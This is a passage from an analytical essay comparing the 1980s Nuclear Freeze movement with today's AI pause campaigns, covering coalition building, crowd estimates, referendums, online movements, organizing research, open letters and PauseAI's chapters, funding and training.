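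Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists had separately begun warning the public about what nuclear war would do, and freeze organizers could offer the same audience something to vote for. Hundreds of national organizations endorsed the freeze, and many had never taken a position on defense before. They included the American Nurses Association, the American Public Health Association, the American Association of School Administrators, the National Education Association and the Young Women's Christian Association.

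Unions were less likely supporters, because organized labor had mostly been hawkish during the Cold War. Even so, 25 national unions backed the freeze, and the AFL-CIO followed in October 1983. By that November, more than 370 city councils and at least one legislative chamber in each of 23 states also supported the campaign.

Much of this support began with activists who took a freeze resolution to an organization they already belonged to. Members often brought their leaders into the movement, the reverse of Oberschall's bloc recruitment, in which leaders bring in their members. A teacher who proposed a resolution at her own association's meeting did not need anyone to introduce her to the group.

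The order of events also suggests that some large organizations waited until the freeze was popular. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, almost the same as in 1982. The bishops' letter and the AFL-CIO's decision came after voters had approved the freeze in most of the places that held a referendum, so neither body risked much public disapproval. Wittner does not date most of the other endorsements, and some may have come early enough to help make the freeze popular.

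### Why the demand travelled well

The freeze proposal could be stated in one sentence. A 1982 ballot question in the Massachusetts towns of Melrose and Stoneham asked whether their state representative should support a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. It passed by 9,612 to 3,345, according to the 1982 returns from the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. SALT II, in contrast, set detailed limits on different kinds of weapons, and peace activists couldn't decide whether it went far enough to deserve support. Kehler thought he could discuss the freeze with his neighbors. His group had first called the proposal a moratorium, then decided that "freeze" was a better name.

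Under the freeze, both sides would stop and each could check on the other, so even someone who thoroughly distrusted the Soviet Union could vote for it. Kehler recalled reporters complaining to his group that they could not find anyone local to argue against it. The organized opposition came from Washington groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Security Council, which had few people in small towns. Their main argument was that the Soviets were ahead and a freeze would "lock us into inferiority".

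The freeze proposal was also easy to adopt in a meeting. Meyer thinks that movements generally grow around demands simple enough for a placard, and a union local or a city council could hear this one, debate it and vote the same evening. But almost none of these votes were binding. A group could pass a resolution without spending money or asking its members to do anything further, and members of Congress later found they could do the same.

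### The rally of 12 June 1982

A coalition of peace groups, not just the Freeze campaign, planned the largest rally of the period, which some of today's AI campaigners look back to. It was timed around a special session of the United Nations on disarmament. Most accounts trace the idea to Cora Weiss, who ran the disarmament program at Riverside Church in Manhattan, and Leslie Cagan was the main organizer, according to the Arms Control Association. The rally almost didn't happen, because the organizers could not agree on whether to focus only on nuclear weapons or also take up racism and other forms of militarism. Those who wanted the broader agenda won, as Maya Deutchman reported from a talk by the historian Vincent Intondi.

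One theme of the rally was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which probably made it easier for unions to take part. Victor Gotbaum, who led a large union of New York's municipal employees, told the crowd how many jobs the weapons money could create in health care, housing and schools. People also came in groups. One woman organized a trainload of 180 from Montauk, at the far end of Long Island, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A potpourri of protesters in New York* (1982). Kehler remembered banners from freeze groups in southern Indiana and Florida. Cagan thought the rally's most important result was that many groups formed to prepare for it and kept working afterwards.

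Nobody counted the crowd, so all the figures for its size are estimates. By mid-afternoon the police estimated that more than 750,000 people were in Central Park, and later accounts usually put the crowd at a million. Reporters at the time gave lower figures. Time's *Throngs protest nuclear arms* described 150,000 marchers joining another 350,000 people in the park, and *Throngs fill Manhattan to protest nuclear weapons* (Montgomery, 1982) gave a range of 500,000 to 700,000.

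There is good reason to distrust any large crowd estimate for Central Park. In 2008 workers with clickers counted 48,538 people at a concert on the Great Lawn, where officials had once reported crowds of nearly a million. A parks official said that the police, the producer and the parks department used to sit in a room and ask one another what the crowd looked like, according to 6sqft's *Why Central Park hasn’t had a six-figure crowd since Garth Brooks’ concert*. The city put the lawn's capacity at 80,000 in 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Central Park Too Small for Antiwar Protest?* The lawn covers 13 acres, or about 52,600 square meters, so even a tightly packed crowd of four people per square meter would be about 210,000. The 1982 crowd also filled several avenues, so these figures don't disprove the estimates, but a million is probably too high. A crowd of 250,000 would still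 be hundreds of times larger than most marches for an AI pause.

### The referendums and the White House response

In fall 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It passed in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the localities. Ranney (1983) counted only the nine states that voted in November, which leaves out Wisconsin, where voters had approved the freeze in September. About 18 million people voted and 60% of them were in favor, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

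That was a clear win, but well below the 72% in the polls. The government's campaign against the freeze may explain part of the difference. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and had told its members to travel the country and attack the idea. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to start the movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

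After the vote, the campaign's leaders put together a delegation that included a Catholic bishop and several scientists, and asked to see the president. They eventually got a form letter thanking them for their support and saying he was too busy.

### How the campaign declined

The House of Representatives came within one vote of passing a freeze resolution in August 1982, when the campaign had hardly begun to lobby. In May 1983 it passed one by about two to one, after a long debate and several amendments. Opponents claimed the amendments had emptied the resolution of meaning, but Kehler thought the freeze was basically intact. He was angry that the same House voted a few weeks later for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Activists began using the term "freeze phonies" for members who had voted for both. Kehler guessed that fewer than 100 of the roughly 250 members who supported the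 resolution really believed in a freeze, and that the others had cast an easy vote to please their constituents. The Republican-controlled Senate then defeated a similar resolution.

Kehler blamed part of the decline on the campaign itself. He and Forsberg had hesitated when Kennedy offered to take up the freeze in early 1982, because they wanted to build a broad local base before going to Washington. Later the campaign broke the freeze into smaller measures that Congress might accept. Kehler thought this confused the work of a lobby, which has to bargain, with that of a citizens' movement, which should hold out for the whole demand. Much of this fits Piven and Cloward's account. The campaign was also wary of civil disobedience, and Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) describes how some of its people eventually left to found a direct-action group called American Peace Test.

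Reagan also competed for the same public. A month before the June rally he announced talks on cutting strategic weapons, which the campaign considered too weak. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that critics called Star Wars. Kehler thought it was a joke at first. When he watched a promotional film for it at the 1984 Republican convention, he assumed that someone had put on the wrong reel, because most of it argued that nuclear deterrence was morally bankrupt. Polls soon found majorities for the shield too, some almost as large as those for the freeze. Kehler concluded that what people prefer in a poll is very different from what they will act on.

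In Meyer's account, this is how such movements usually end. People stop marching once political institutions appear able to manage the problem, whether or not they have solved it. His earlier article, *Peace Protest and Policy* (Meyer 1993), pointed out that American nuclear policy had been fairly stable for four decades while protest against it rose and fell enormously. *A Winter of Discontent* (Meyer 1990), his history of the Freeze, credits the movement's rise partly to changes in policy, which gave it an opening, and partly to the activists' own efforts. That opening helps to explain why Forsberg's idea took off only after 1980. Kehler's colleagues joked that the campaign doubled in size whenever Reagan spoke.

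Coalitions as broad as the Freeze are also easy to divide. Rochon and Meyer's *Coalitions and Political Movements* uses coalition theory to explain the campaign's successes and failures. Once the superpowers began negotiating, a mayor who had wanted only that could be content, while an AFSC organizer who saw the freeze as a first step toward abolition could not.

The 1984 election was the turning point for the activists themselves. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, hedged in public after sounding committed in meetings with disarmament leaders, and Reagan was reelected easily. The campaign's conference that December was its largest yet, so its core had not given up, but many members were soon spending most of their time opposing American aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In 1987 the campaign merged with the National Committee for a Sane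 Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, to form what is now Peace Action. Early in 1982 a State Department official had told Forsberg and Kehler that citizen protests were all flashes in the pan. That was badly wrong about 1982, but it was closer to right over the next five years as the campaign declined.

### Did the Freeze change Reagan's policy?

The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a bilateral freeze, so the dispute over the campaign's influence concerns less direct effects. Wittner makes the strongest claims for that influence. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated. But in April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In fall 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps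 he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This remark is Wittner's best evidence, because Reagan himself tied the change of course to public pressure. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, credited the disarmament movements with shaping his thinking.

Others attribute the change to Reagan's own convictions. Martin and Annelise Anderson describe him as hating nuclear weapons and fighting a "secret war" against them. If they are right, he might have sought cuts without any rallies. The timing partly supports this view, since the major agreements came after 1985, when the Freeze was already shrinking and Reagan had found a willing partner in Moscow. The AFSC organizer, who gives the movement much of the credit, also mentions the 1983 scare, when a NATO war game came close to setting off a real war.

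Meyer warns against judging the movement's influence from memoirs, because officials prefer to claim the credit. He looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests, and finds one in the Reagan administration's return to arms control in the early 1980s. He argues that this return gave Gorbachev room for the reforms that ended the Cold War. The evidence that the protests influenced the administration is fairly convincing, because McFarlane admitted that the White House saw the movement as a threat to its weapons program and possibly to Reagan's reelection. The movement's influence on later events, including the treaties, is less certain because they have more possible causes.

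### How far the comparison with an AI pause holds

The freeze and the pause are both demands that competitors stop at the same time. Forsberg's decisive change was to call for a halt by two countries instead of one. Demis Hassabis has set the same kind of condition for an AI pause, and meeting it would answer the objection Casar described to a purely domestic pause. The counterargument is also much the same, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The record of 1982 suggests that American voters and organizations may accept a mutual halt much more readily than a unilateral one.

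An AI pause is harder to describe in a sentence than the nuclear freeze was. The freeze covered the "testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons, and everyone agreed on which weapons were nuclear. A pause proposal has to specify which AI systems it covers, as the Sanders–Casar bill does with its computing threshold, and when the pause would end. Campaigners could leave out those details and ask a town meeting whether the United States and China should both stop building more powerful AI. The freeze resolutions were nearly as vague, which helped them pass but later allowed Congress to vote for both the freeze and the MX missile in the same month.

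The two campaigns also ask different things of the organizations that endorse them. By 1980 people had known for 35 years what a nuclear bomb does to a city, and marchers from Hiroshima walked in the New York rally. No AI system has caused comparable destruction. Associations of nurses and school administrators could also support a freeze without giving up anything their members relied on at work. An association that endorses an AI pause today may have many members who use AI systems every day, and some who would like better ones.

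The greatest difference between the Freeze and the AI pause campaign is that the Freeze could draw on existing organizations. The groups that published the Call were campaigning for a moratorium before Forsberg spoke to them. AFSC had staff in several New England states, and Kehler had already run ballot campaigns. The meeting that led to SANE took place 25 years before the rally, according to the Museum of the City of New York's *Nuclear Disarmament*. The first groups to demand an AI pause had to recruit staff, set up chapters and gain experience after 2023. Like the Freeze, the sit-ins spread with help from existing organizations, which had been founded to fight segregation.

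The nurses, mayors and school administrators are the better evidence that a technical demand can win over organizations with no prior interest in it. They joined within five years of the Call, some probably much sooner. But they benefited from earlier work by peace groups. The rally in Central Park came 26 months after the Call, which founded Forsberg's campaign, and a quarter of a century after SANE's first meeting.

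## Online campaigns and movements without established organizations

Organizers no longer need years to draw a large crowd. In 2013 police burned the tents of a small group defending Gezi Park in Istanbul, and within days hundreds of thousands of people were protesting across Turkey. No party, union or campaign group had planned the protests. Protests like these are the most obvious objection to the claim that AI marches are small because they lack established organizations.

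### Connective action

In *The Logic of Connective Action*, Bennett and Segerberg (2012) named the newer kind of protest "connective action". In ordinary collective action, an organization has to win people over to a shared identity and a common account of the problem, then spend money and staff time getting them to act. In connective action, people share personal versions of a loose theme through their own online networks. The Occupy Wall Street slogan "We are the 99 percent" worked this way because anyone with a debt or a rent bill could attach a story to it without agreeing to a program.

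Olson's free-rider problem is weaker in online campaigns. Posting takes almost no effort, and people enjoy expressing themselves and getting a response, so nobody has to reward them for taking part. In some campaigns, established groups still work in the background, supplying websites and slogans that people can adapt. In others, such as Occupy and the Spanish *indignados* in 2011, the participants did nearly everything themselves.

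A pause in frontier AI development is hard to promote through personal stories shared online. Many people have a story about losing a commission to AI or about a child's use of a chatbot, but very few have one about a system escaping human control.

### What happened at Gezi Park

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci interviewed hundreds of Gezi protesters. One man had barely used his Twitter account before the day the tents burned. That day he followed the news on it at work, walked to the square at seven in the evening and found thousands of people there. *Twitter and Tear Gas* (Tufekci, 2017) also cites a Turkish polling firm's survey, in which only about 21% of the protesters had ties to a party or a nongovernmental organization, and 69% of those in the park had first heard about the protest through social media. Oberschall's theory of bloc recruitment would predict nearly the opposite, with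 most protesters recruited through groups they already belonged to.

The protesters' difficulties began when the government offered to talk, because they had no leaders to send. Officials first invited a group that included television actors, and people in the park jeered. Officials then picked activists and heads of organizations, who came back with an offer to put the park's future to a national vote, which some people cheered and others booed. The next day protesters discussed the offer for about nine hours in groups of several hundred, but nobody had settled who could vote or whether a decision would bind anyone. Some began taking down their tents while others stayed. The prime minister announced that the offer was final, and a few hours later the police cleared the park. The park's trees survived, at least for a time. The ruling party won two major elections in less than a year.

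Tufekci calls it a "tactical freeze" when protesters who agreed only on coming to a square can't agree on what to do next, so they keep returning there. She blames the speed at which they assembled. A committee that runs a car pool every day for a year, as one did during the Montgomery bus boycott, also learns how to settle quarrels and whom to trust with decisions. She calls these side benefits of tedious shared work "network internalities", and protesters who organize with a hashtag and an online spreadsheet miss most of them.

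Tufekci also thinks that governments now interpret crowds differently. A march that took six months to prepare used to show officials that its organizers could do other difficult things, such as swing an election. A crowd of the same size gathered in a week is a much weaker threat. For the same reason, she refuses to call these movements failures. The March on Washington in 1963 came near the peak of a long campaign, whereas a big protest today may be the start of a movement.

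Leaderlessness has advantages too. During the 2011 uprising in Egypt, officials summoned Wael Ghonim, who ran the Facebook page where many protesters had gathered. He could not have sold out the movement, because nobody in Tahrir Square took orders from him. Tufekci's cases are mostly left-wing, antiauthoritarian movements whose members distrusted leaders on principle, so it is hard to say how much of the freeze comes from the internet and how much from their politics. Pause groups have founders, staff and an agreed demand. They may be less prone to a freeze, but they also haven't had a mass protest like Gezi.

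### Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion

Fridays for Future has the better claim to have built a large movement from nothing. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. The organizers counted more than a million strikers worldwide on 15 March 2019, and claimed more than six million for the week beginning 20 September. Official figures were sometimes much lower. In New York the organizers claimed 250,000 people, while the mayor's office gave a figure of about 60,000.

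On 15 March 2019, more than a million people joined the school climate strike with little help from unions, environmental groups or schools. Mattias Wahlström and colleagues surveyed strikers in 13 European cities that day and found that friends and schoolmates did much of the recruiting and that participants had little attachment to established environmental organizations. By the September strikes, unions and environmental groups were helping, and New York's public schools had agreed to excuse pupils who joined.

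The strikers did, however, have schools, which bring hundreds of people of the same age into one building every weekday, where others notice when a pupil walks out. Black colleges had played much the same role in the sit-ins. Striking also required no central funds and no permission from a national office. The strikes therefore count against the claim that movements need organizations to recruit for them, but they do not show whether movements need places where people already meet.

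When the pandemic closed schools in spring 2020, the Fridays for Future strikes moved online. Later turnouts, though still large in Germany, did not return to the 2019 level. In October 2023 the German branch publicly distanced itself from posts about the Gaza war on the movement's international account. This was the kind of quarrel Tufekci describes, since no body had the authority to decide who spoke for everyone. The German branch was the strongest and lasted better than most, but it still ended up looking for an established partner. In March 2023 it struck alongside public transport workers from ver.di, a large service union.

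Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, drew smaller crowds but asked more of them. In April 2019 its supporters blocked several sites in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,100 people. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May. The group had wanted net zero emissions by 2025, but the government legislated for 2050. Its rise was also less spontaneous than it looked, because its founders came out of an earlier activist network called Rising Up!, gave recruiting talks in local halls and trained volunteers in small groups that would act together.

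Anyone who accepted Extinction Rebellion's principles could act in its name, so the group grew easily but could hardly restrain its activists. In October 2019, a few of them climbed onto an Underground train at Canning Town, in a poor part of east London, although an internal poll had shown that most members opposed disrupting the Tube. Commuters dragged them off the roof, and the footage did the group lasting harm.

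On 1 January 2023 the British group announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and try to attract larger numbers instead. It signed up about 200 other organizations, including environmental charities and a civil service union, for a four-day gathering outside Parliament that April. It had hoped for 100,000 people but estimated that tens of thousands came, and the government conceded nothing. Support from established organizations did not revive a campaign that had already lost momentum, so endorsements alone may not fill AI marches either.

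### No Kings

The No Kings protests against President Trump fall between the two models. Indivisible, which has had local groups across the United States since Trump's first term, called the protests of 18 October 2025 with the activist network 50501, MoveOn, the American Civil Liberties Union and others. The American Federation of Teachers and the Service Employees International Union joined them. Many people still found their local event on a website or in a friend's post, and people could attend without belonging to an organization.

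The organizers claimed that nearly 7 million people attended about 2,700 events. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris and The Xylom, a newsroom in Atlanta, gathered counts from individual events, estimated the missing ones and put the total between about 5 and 6.5 million. Even the low figure is about one American in seventy. Estimates for single cities also differed, particularly in Washington, and the organizers had an incentive to prefer the higher ones.

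The large number of locations is the best sign that local groups mattered. A million people can learn about a protest from one post, but someone in each town still has to get a permit, find volunteers and bring a loudspeaker. Anger at Trump was also far more widespread than fear of superintelligence, and all the protests were on the same date, so it is unclear how many people would have come without Indivisible or the unions.

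### Mobilizing and organizing

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied why some local groups have far more active members than others. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she spent two years comparing chapters within two national associations, which she gave the pseudonyms People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors. She chose six pairs of chapters. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but one had far more active members. The pairing rules out some explanations for the difference, such as a richer town or a more popular cause.

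Han's terms are now standard among campaigners. Mobilizing means getting already motivated people to act. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary for campaigners, notes that mobilizers tend to count signatures and e-mails. Organizing means building people's motivation, skills and capacity to lead, so that they come back and bring others. Han also described lone wolves, who rely on research and legal briefs and hardly involve the public. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science site, she said the most active groups combined organizing with a "hard-nosed" approach to mobilizing.

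The clearest difference between the chapters was social. According to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, all three high-engagement environmental chapters held happy hours, dinners or bike rides that also had a political purpose, and none of the low-engagement ones did. Low-engagement chapters gave volunteers jobs they could do alone, such as writing for the newsletter. In two of the high-engagement chapters, people met every week or month to call other members, and started the evening with snacks. One man who finished his calls early stayed to keep his friends company.

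The successful chapters also let volunteers plan events, while the weaker ones gave them instructions that staff had simplified in advance. Two of the successful chapters set up teams with a defined goal and an end date. In other chapters, volunteers could sit on a standing committee for months with little to do.

Twelve chapters is a small sample, and an active membership may lead to more gatherings as well as result from them. The low-engagement chapters held fewer partly because they couldn't get enough people to make a happy hour worthwhile. Han's field experiments help separate cause from effect. Organizations that treated people as if they had a relationship with them, by responding to their goals and referring to a shared past, got more of them to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. She ran these experiments online, so an e-mail list can be more personal than it usually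 is.

Organizing is slow, and most groups avoid it if they can. Han (2013), in *Civic Associations and Political Activism in Health & Environmental Politics*, argued that associations invest deeply in activists "only when they have to", which is when their plan for winning depends on reaching large numbers of people. A group that plans to win by briefing lawmakers doesn't need to make that investment.

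Jane McAlevey, a union organizer who became a scholar, set a stricter standard in *No Shortcuts* (2016), under which organizing has to reach people who do not yet agree. The organizer begins with a bounded group, such as everyone who works in a hospital, and finds the people the others trust. They are often not the keenest activists, and some start out hostile. The organizer then sets "structure tests", actions of increasing difficulty that show how much of the whole group will follow. The first might be a petition that most of the workers sign openly, and the last a strike. Before the Chicago teachers' strike of 2012, close to 90% of the union's entire membership voted to authorize it. Even Han's best chapters fall short of this standard, because their members had chosen to join a group they already agreed with.

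Eric Blanc, who studies labor, argues in *We Are the Union* (2025) that intensive organizing by paid staff costs too much to reach enough workers to rebuild the labor movement, and that workers with some online help can train one another. In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler defend mass protest on the grounds that it can shift public opinion faster than organizers can through conversations. For a pause campaign, cost is a smaller problem than intensive organizing's need for a bounded group. A hospital has a staff list, but there's no list of everyone whom superintelligence might harm, so campaigners would have to borrow one from a group such as a congregation or a union. The method is also slow, and some campaigners think they have only a few years.

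### Open letters and messages to lawmakers

Organizers of AI campaigns have mostly asked people to do things they can do alone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the 2023 pause letter, which eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. Some of the early ones were fake. The letter included no further action for signatories. The laboratories did not pause development, and the signatories did not form a network of local groups. PauseAI, which does have chapters, started separately that spring.

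The institute's October 2025 statement demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety*. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, which was good evidence that the demand could attract people who agree on little else. But signers couldn't learn from the statement who else in their town had signed, and the institute set up no local groups. There might be enough signers for a meeting in every large city if somebody had their addresses and organized one.

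ControlAI, a British campaign group that also works in the United States, asks for slightly more. Its website finds a visitor's representative and drafts a message to edit and send, which takes about a minute. By the group's count, people had sent tens of thousands of these messages by autumn 2025. By December, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Its staff had also been briefing many of them in person, so it is hard to attribute much of that support to the messages. In Han's terms, ControlAI combines competent mobilizing with lone-wolf work. The campaign produced a mailing list and some political support, but apparently no chapters.

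### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT claimed the largest numbers of any AI campaign, but they are the hardest to interpret. It began early in 2026, when public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. Organizers first reported more than 17,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, a figure that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* described as difficult to verify.

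OpenAI then made a deal with the Pentagon after its rival Anthropic had a standoff with the Pentagon. By 2 March the campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had "taken action" (Farrant 2026, *Cancel ChatGPT*). Its next figure, 2.5 million, included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media, according to Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. *Raving Against the Machine*, which is based on interviews with the organizers, put the number at over four million.

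ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so 2.5 million would be under 0.3% of them even if every one had left. Most users pay nothing, though, and losing a smaller number of paying customers would hurt OpenAI more. The boycott also had little to do with a pause. Organizers pointed people toward Gemini, Claude and open-source models, and Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* concluded that the boycott was not an anti-AI movement. Subscribers who switched to paid versions of Gemini or Claude would still be funding a frontier laboratory.

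A boycott can build a movement when people need one another's help to keep it up, as they did in the Montgomery bus boycott. Someone who cancels ChatGPT can switch to another website without anyone's help. QuitGPT does not seem to have produced any lasting local groups, and its organizers gave people little reason to form them.

### The employees' letter

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, already shared workplaces. One early version listed 1,171 names. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 in early August. The signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the effort, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination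 to pace automated research*.

The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Counting them as supporters of a pause would therefore be a mistake, although some of them probably are.

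*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces figures showing that, on the evening the letter was published, signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and included sales and other non-research staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. McAlevey would still have called the letter a failed structure test. An employee's signature is also weak evidence of whether she would defy her chief executive when he has signed too.

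The letter asked employees for nothing more, but some were already talking to one another. John Schulman, one of the signers, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people who were worried could now see how many others were too. That may be the most useful thing an open letter does inside a workplace, where signers can easily find each other.

The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in protest in September, employees at several companies discussed organizing in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, which is much closer to the campaigners' demand. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants "stronger safeguards" and supports employees who want to act together. It is the closest thing to a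 lasting group in any of these five campaigns, but it can't be credited to the letter, because alarm at the July breakout was already bringing employees together.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for going further. American law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, and this may cover researchers who fear losing their jobs to AI that automates its own research. The researchers' scarcity matters more than the law, since a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best researchers threatened to leave. Employees at rival laboratories could also agree to refuse the same work, with less antitrust risk than their employers would face. All of this depends on employees wanting the same thing, because researchers who walk out together have to agree on what would bring them back. The Decoder pointed out that the comments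 published beside the signatures showed employees disagreeing.

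## PauseAI and other pause groups: chapters, volunteers and membership

The open letters and the ChatGPT boycott left behind mailing lists but very few local groups. PauseAI tried to build local groups from the beginning. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and its first members met in weekly calls. Alistair Stewart organized its first British protest that year, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Joseph Miller was the only other person who attended, according to Miller's account in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

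Miller now runs PauseAI UK. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days, but its marches still draw hundreds.

### Global, US and UK

Three organizations share the PauseAI name, and even sympathetic donors confuse them. PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation dating from February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Meindertsma chairs its board. Maxime Fournes took over as chief executive around December 2025. He had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two unpaid years on the campaign, mostly building the French chapter. Before he took over, a leadership group of about 20 people set the direction, with different members attending each meeting. Fournes replaced it with a small paid team, including an organizing director, Irina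 Tavera, and a communications director, Jonathan Moody. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders now advise through a council.

In March 2026 PauseAI Global adopted a charter that describes the movement as a federation (PauseAI Global, 2026). A local group can be any informal gathering in a city or country, but it needs approval from the national lead or the organizing director before it can use PauseAI's resources and appear on the website. A chapter is a recognized unit with a core team that has shown it can run sustained campaigns. Chapters choose their own activities, but they may not contradict the federation's shared documents, and the global office can withdraw their license to use the name.

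PauseAI UK belongs to this federation, but PauseAI US does not. The US group has its own executive director, Holly Elmore, its own donors and only informal dealings with the rest. When Global's leaders appealed for money around June 2026, they mentioned the US group only to say that it was separate. Some readers objected that nobody could judge one organization without knowing its history with the other. A staff member promised a fuller account once the team had checked its facts.

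In early 2026 PauseAI listed national leaders in 13 countries. Most were in Europe, including Britain, and the others were in the United States, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Nigeria. Volunteers founded a Belgian group soon afterwards. PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia, which is a serious gap for a campaign whose central demand is a treaty that China would have to sign. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in April 2026 and hoped for about 75 by the end of the year. The federation doesn't seem to publish a total for local groups or say how many people attend them.

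### Money and paid staff

PauseAI Global's leaders say that all their work since 2023 has cost less than $600,000. According to Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled page *PauseAI — annual-revenue*, the Dutch foundation reported €715,000 from donors up to December 2025. The figures might be compatible if one counts spending and the other income. Either way, the organization has had little money. In their June appeal, its leaders said they would run out in October 2026. They wanted $300,000 a year to keep operating and about $1 million to grow as planned, which would include hiring a fundraiser so that PauseAI would be "never again one grant away from closing".

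PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global paid for all of it until the middle of 2026, when the new federal model required the British group to raise its own money. The group was still organizing marches that November. PauseAI France has staff on its own payroll, and Global's leaders call it their first self-sustaining chapter.

PauseAI US's latest known revenue is $288,319 for 2024, a figure Longterm Wiki takes from a tax return. In an earlier appeal, the group budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries alone, about 90% of that sum. One donor gave $90,000 toward its work in the first half of 2025, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*, a page on a site for charitable grants. That is about a third of the salary budget from one person, whereas a union's income comes from thousands of people who each pay a little.

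### What "member" means and how volunteers join

PauseAI groups define "member" differently. The French chapter has more than a hundred dues-paying members. In Britain, members register online for free. PauseAI Global's leaders say that every member signs a code of conduct, but they describe the movement's size as "thousands of supporters and volunteers" and give no number of members.

About 200 people a month apply to volunteer across the federation, and its leaders say some chapters can't absorb them all. A new volunteer usually starts with small tasks, such as handing out leaflets or e-mailing a representative through Activoice, a tool that personalizes the message in under a minute. The British group has its own website, Catalyse, where volunteers choose an action and later propose projects and recruit others to them. In 2025, PauseAI said volunteers could also join a project team with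 its own leader and chat channel.

The German chapter has the clearest route from volunteer to organizer. Someone in a city shows interest, or the chapter finds a likely leader among local people in AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A full-time volunteer then plans the first event with the newcomers, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers. The new group joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the national team tries to make sure it would survive losing its leader. Han's most active chapters also let volunteers plan events.

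PauseAI recommends that people starting a national group look for members in effective altruism and AI safety groups, go to networking events, and hold a launch with good speakers and journalists, as Fournes did in France. PauseAI therefore had an existing network to recruit from, but it was small, and most of its members had already thought about the danger. PauseAI Global's leaders know the research on recruitment through personal ties, and cite a 1980 study of Nichiren Shoshu Buddhists that sociologists also cite. Volunteers can recruit their friends, but few of them lead an organization that could join as a whole.

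A few volunteers give up a great deal. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation.

### What PauseCon trains people to do

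PauseCon is the groups' training conference. The first, in London in June 2025, drew about 60 volunteers. They heard from speakers such as the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, learned about the technical side of regulating AI, handed out flyers and held a protest. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from 15 countries and ended with a public conference at the European Parliament, which eight of the parliament's members attended. According to PauseAI's leaders, attendees founded the Belgian group and a project for volunteer lawyers within weeks.

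PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026, where it taught volunteers grassroots lobbying. The organizers arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. They told volunteers to ask for a global treaty halting frontier AI development and for public statements about extinction risk, with a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks as the fallback. Volunteers practiced explaining that China would not want to lose control of AI either, and that inspectors could verify a halt because few companies make the chips. They learned to be polite and to follow up with the offices. They also protested in front of the Capitol, but there seems to be no published count of attendance.

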